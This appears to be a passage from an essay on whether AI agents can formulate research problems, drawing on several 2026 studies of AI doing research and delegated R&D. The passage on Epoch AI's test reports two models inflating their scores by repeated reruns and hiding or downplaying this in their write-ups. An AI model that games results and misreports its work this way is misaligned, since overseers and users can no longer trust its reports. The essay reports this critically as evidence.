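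No such test can show that the description was right. If the owner didn't mention also wanting work for an apprentice who can make only chairs, a perfect translation produces the wrong plan. Similarly, a language model could write flawless code for the instruction "predict each patient's medical costs for next year", and the health plan would still be predicting the wrong thing. The owner and the health plan did the earlier stages of formulation themselves when they decided what to write.

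### From exact questions to open ones

AI has recently solved some very hard problems that were already stated exactly. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is an exact claim about where a certain function equals zero. *Q* (2026), a page on how much AI has accelerated discovery, describes how Anthropic obtained a result on it. A staff member who was not a mathematician prompted the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, and the model made the mathematical choices from there. *Q* warns that simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution. In this case, generations of mathematicians had already settled what to prove and why it mattered.

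AI also speeds up work towards a fixed target. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and knew from the start that run time was the measure of success. They had help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

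AI systems can still fail when the target is fixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

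Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Neither model had to choose what to measure, so their failure is more evidence about inventing and testing methods than about formulating problems.

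### Two research questions for an agent

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left more of the formulation to AI. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave the central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked one of the paper's authors to review the result. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. Each had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

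The paper's authors wrote the questions but gave no hints about promising approaches:

| | Personas | Shift detection |
|---|---|---|
| Research statement | Can one break a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's internal weights? | Can one build an alarm that goes off when a certain kind of prediction model becomes less accurate on new, unlabelled data? |
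| Other requirements | A method, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and a test on behaviour the agent hadn't trained for | A theoretical justification, a test on data, and a reason why the method suits this kind of model in particular |
| Left to the agent | Which traits, how to measure them, which data, and what would count as evidence | Which warning signs, which data, what to compare the alarm with, and when to abandon an approach |

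The agents therefore started with a research statement and had to supply most of the system specification and computational procedure. They handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help, and both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to the authors' early ideas. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' later choices were much worse than their first ones. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, mostly on data it had altered, and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then changed the question and, instead of building an alarm from the model's internal workings, argued that no such alarm could beat simpler methods. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge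 leap". Both agents still had more than half of their language-model budget when they finished.

CarCorp's team also replaced its question when the first one proved too hard, so people have this fault too. The experiment may also have encouraged it, because the agent had to submit a paper and couldn't report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the agent towards a negative result. A second run of the same task with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults, although that agent did find data with a real shift.

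Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the core researchers are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they point out. The results may date quickly too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newer models did better on Epoch AI's task, but they had probably learned about the human technique in training, and they still didn't fully match it.

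### Do agents notice a bad target?

The personas experiment provides some evidence that an AI agent can recognise a poor measure when its job is to look for one. The agent measured how wordy a language model was by counting words from a fixed list. The human reviewer criticised the agent's measures as weak and possibly circular. A separate copy of the AI, acting as a referee, had raised much the same objection, asking "how does a fixed lexicon measure verbosity rather than topic?"

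The agent made little use of such criticism. Over about fifteen rounds of review, the AI referee never accepted a draft, and the agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats instead of changing the design. The referee also mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as similarly important. Kirgis and colleagues connect this to a known weakness of language models, which often fail to question the premise of a request. They caution that they can't tell how good the AI referee's judgement was, because it never saw a paper worth accepting.

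Neither research experiment gave an agent a bad target to see whether it would object. A direct test could give an agent records that contain both costs and illnesses and ask it to "find the patients who most need help". Researchers could then count how often the agent predicts cost, asks what "need" means or warns about unequal access to care. They would have to invent an unfamiliar case, since current models were probably trained on text about the 2019 hospital study. They would also need cases with a sound target, because otherwise an agent that objects to everything would get a perfect score.

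### Should people delegate this step?

People who favour delegation can point out that humans often formulate problems badly. Data scientists chose medical costs as a measure of need, and the students in the target experiment drifted without noticing. An agent could examine hundreds of candidate formulations, read the research on each and run the checks that busy teams skip. Companies already delegate a good deal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly underspecified prompt. The article also reports Anthropic's estimate that humans make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of work.

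That percentage counts all decisions equally. In the hospital study, changing one decision, what to predict, nearly doubled the share of Black patients whom the model selected. A team that delegates 95 of every 100 decisions could be keeping the most important ones or only trivial ones.

Delegation also leaves people with more to check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question such agents raise for science. A scientist can test many hypotheses by experiment, but no experiment can settle whether "need" should mean present illness, future danger or likely benefit from a programme. An agent can set out these meanings and their consequences, but patients and regulators can't hold a language model to account for choosing one, as they can a health plan. The misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's test are another reason not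 to accept an agent's account of its own target.

The evidence so far favours dividing the work. People would write down the intended outcome, and software would propose targets, look for flaws and train the models. Because high prediction scores can make a target seem more relevant, people who know the field should judge relevance before they see the scores. They might then find that nobody can predict their preferred target, as with sepsis twelve hours ahead, and have to choose another, but they would know how much relevance they were giving up.
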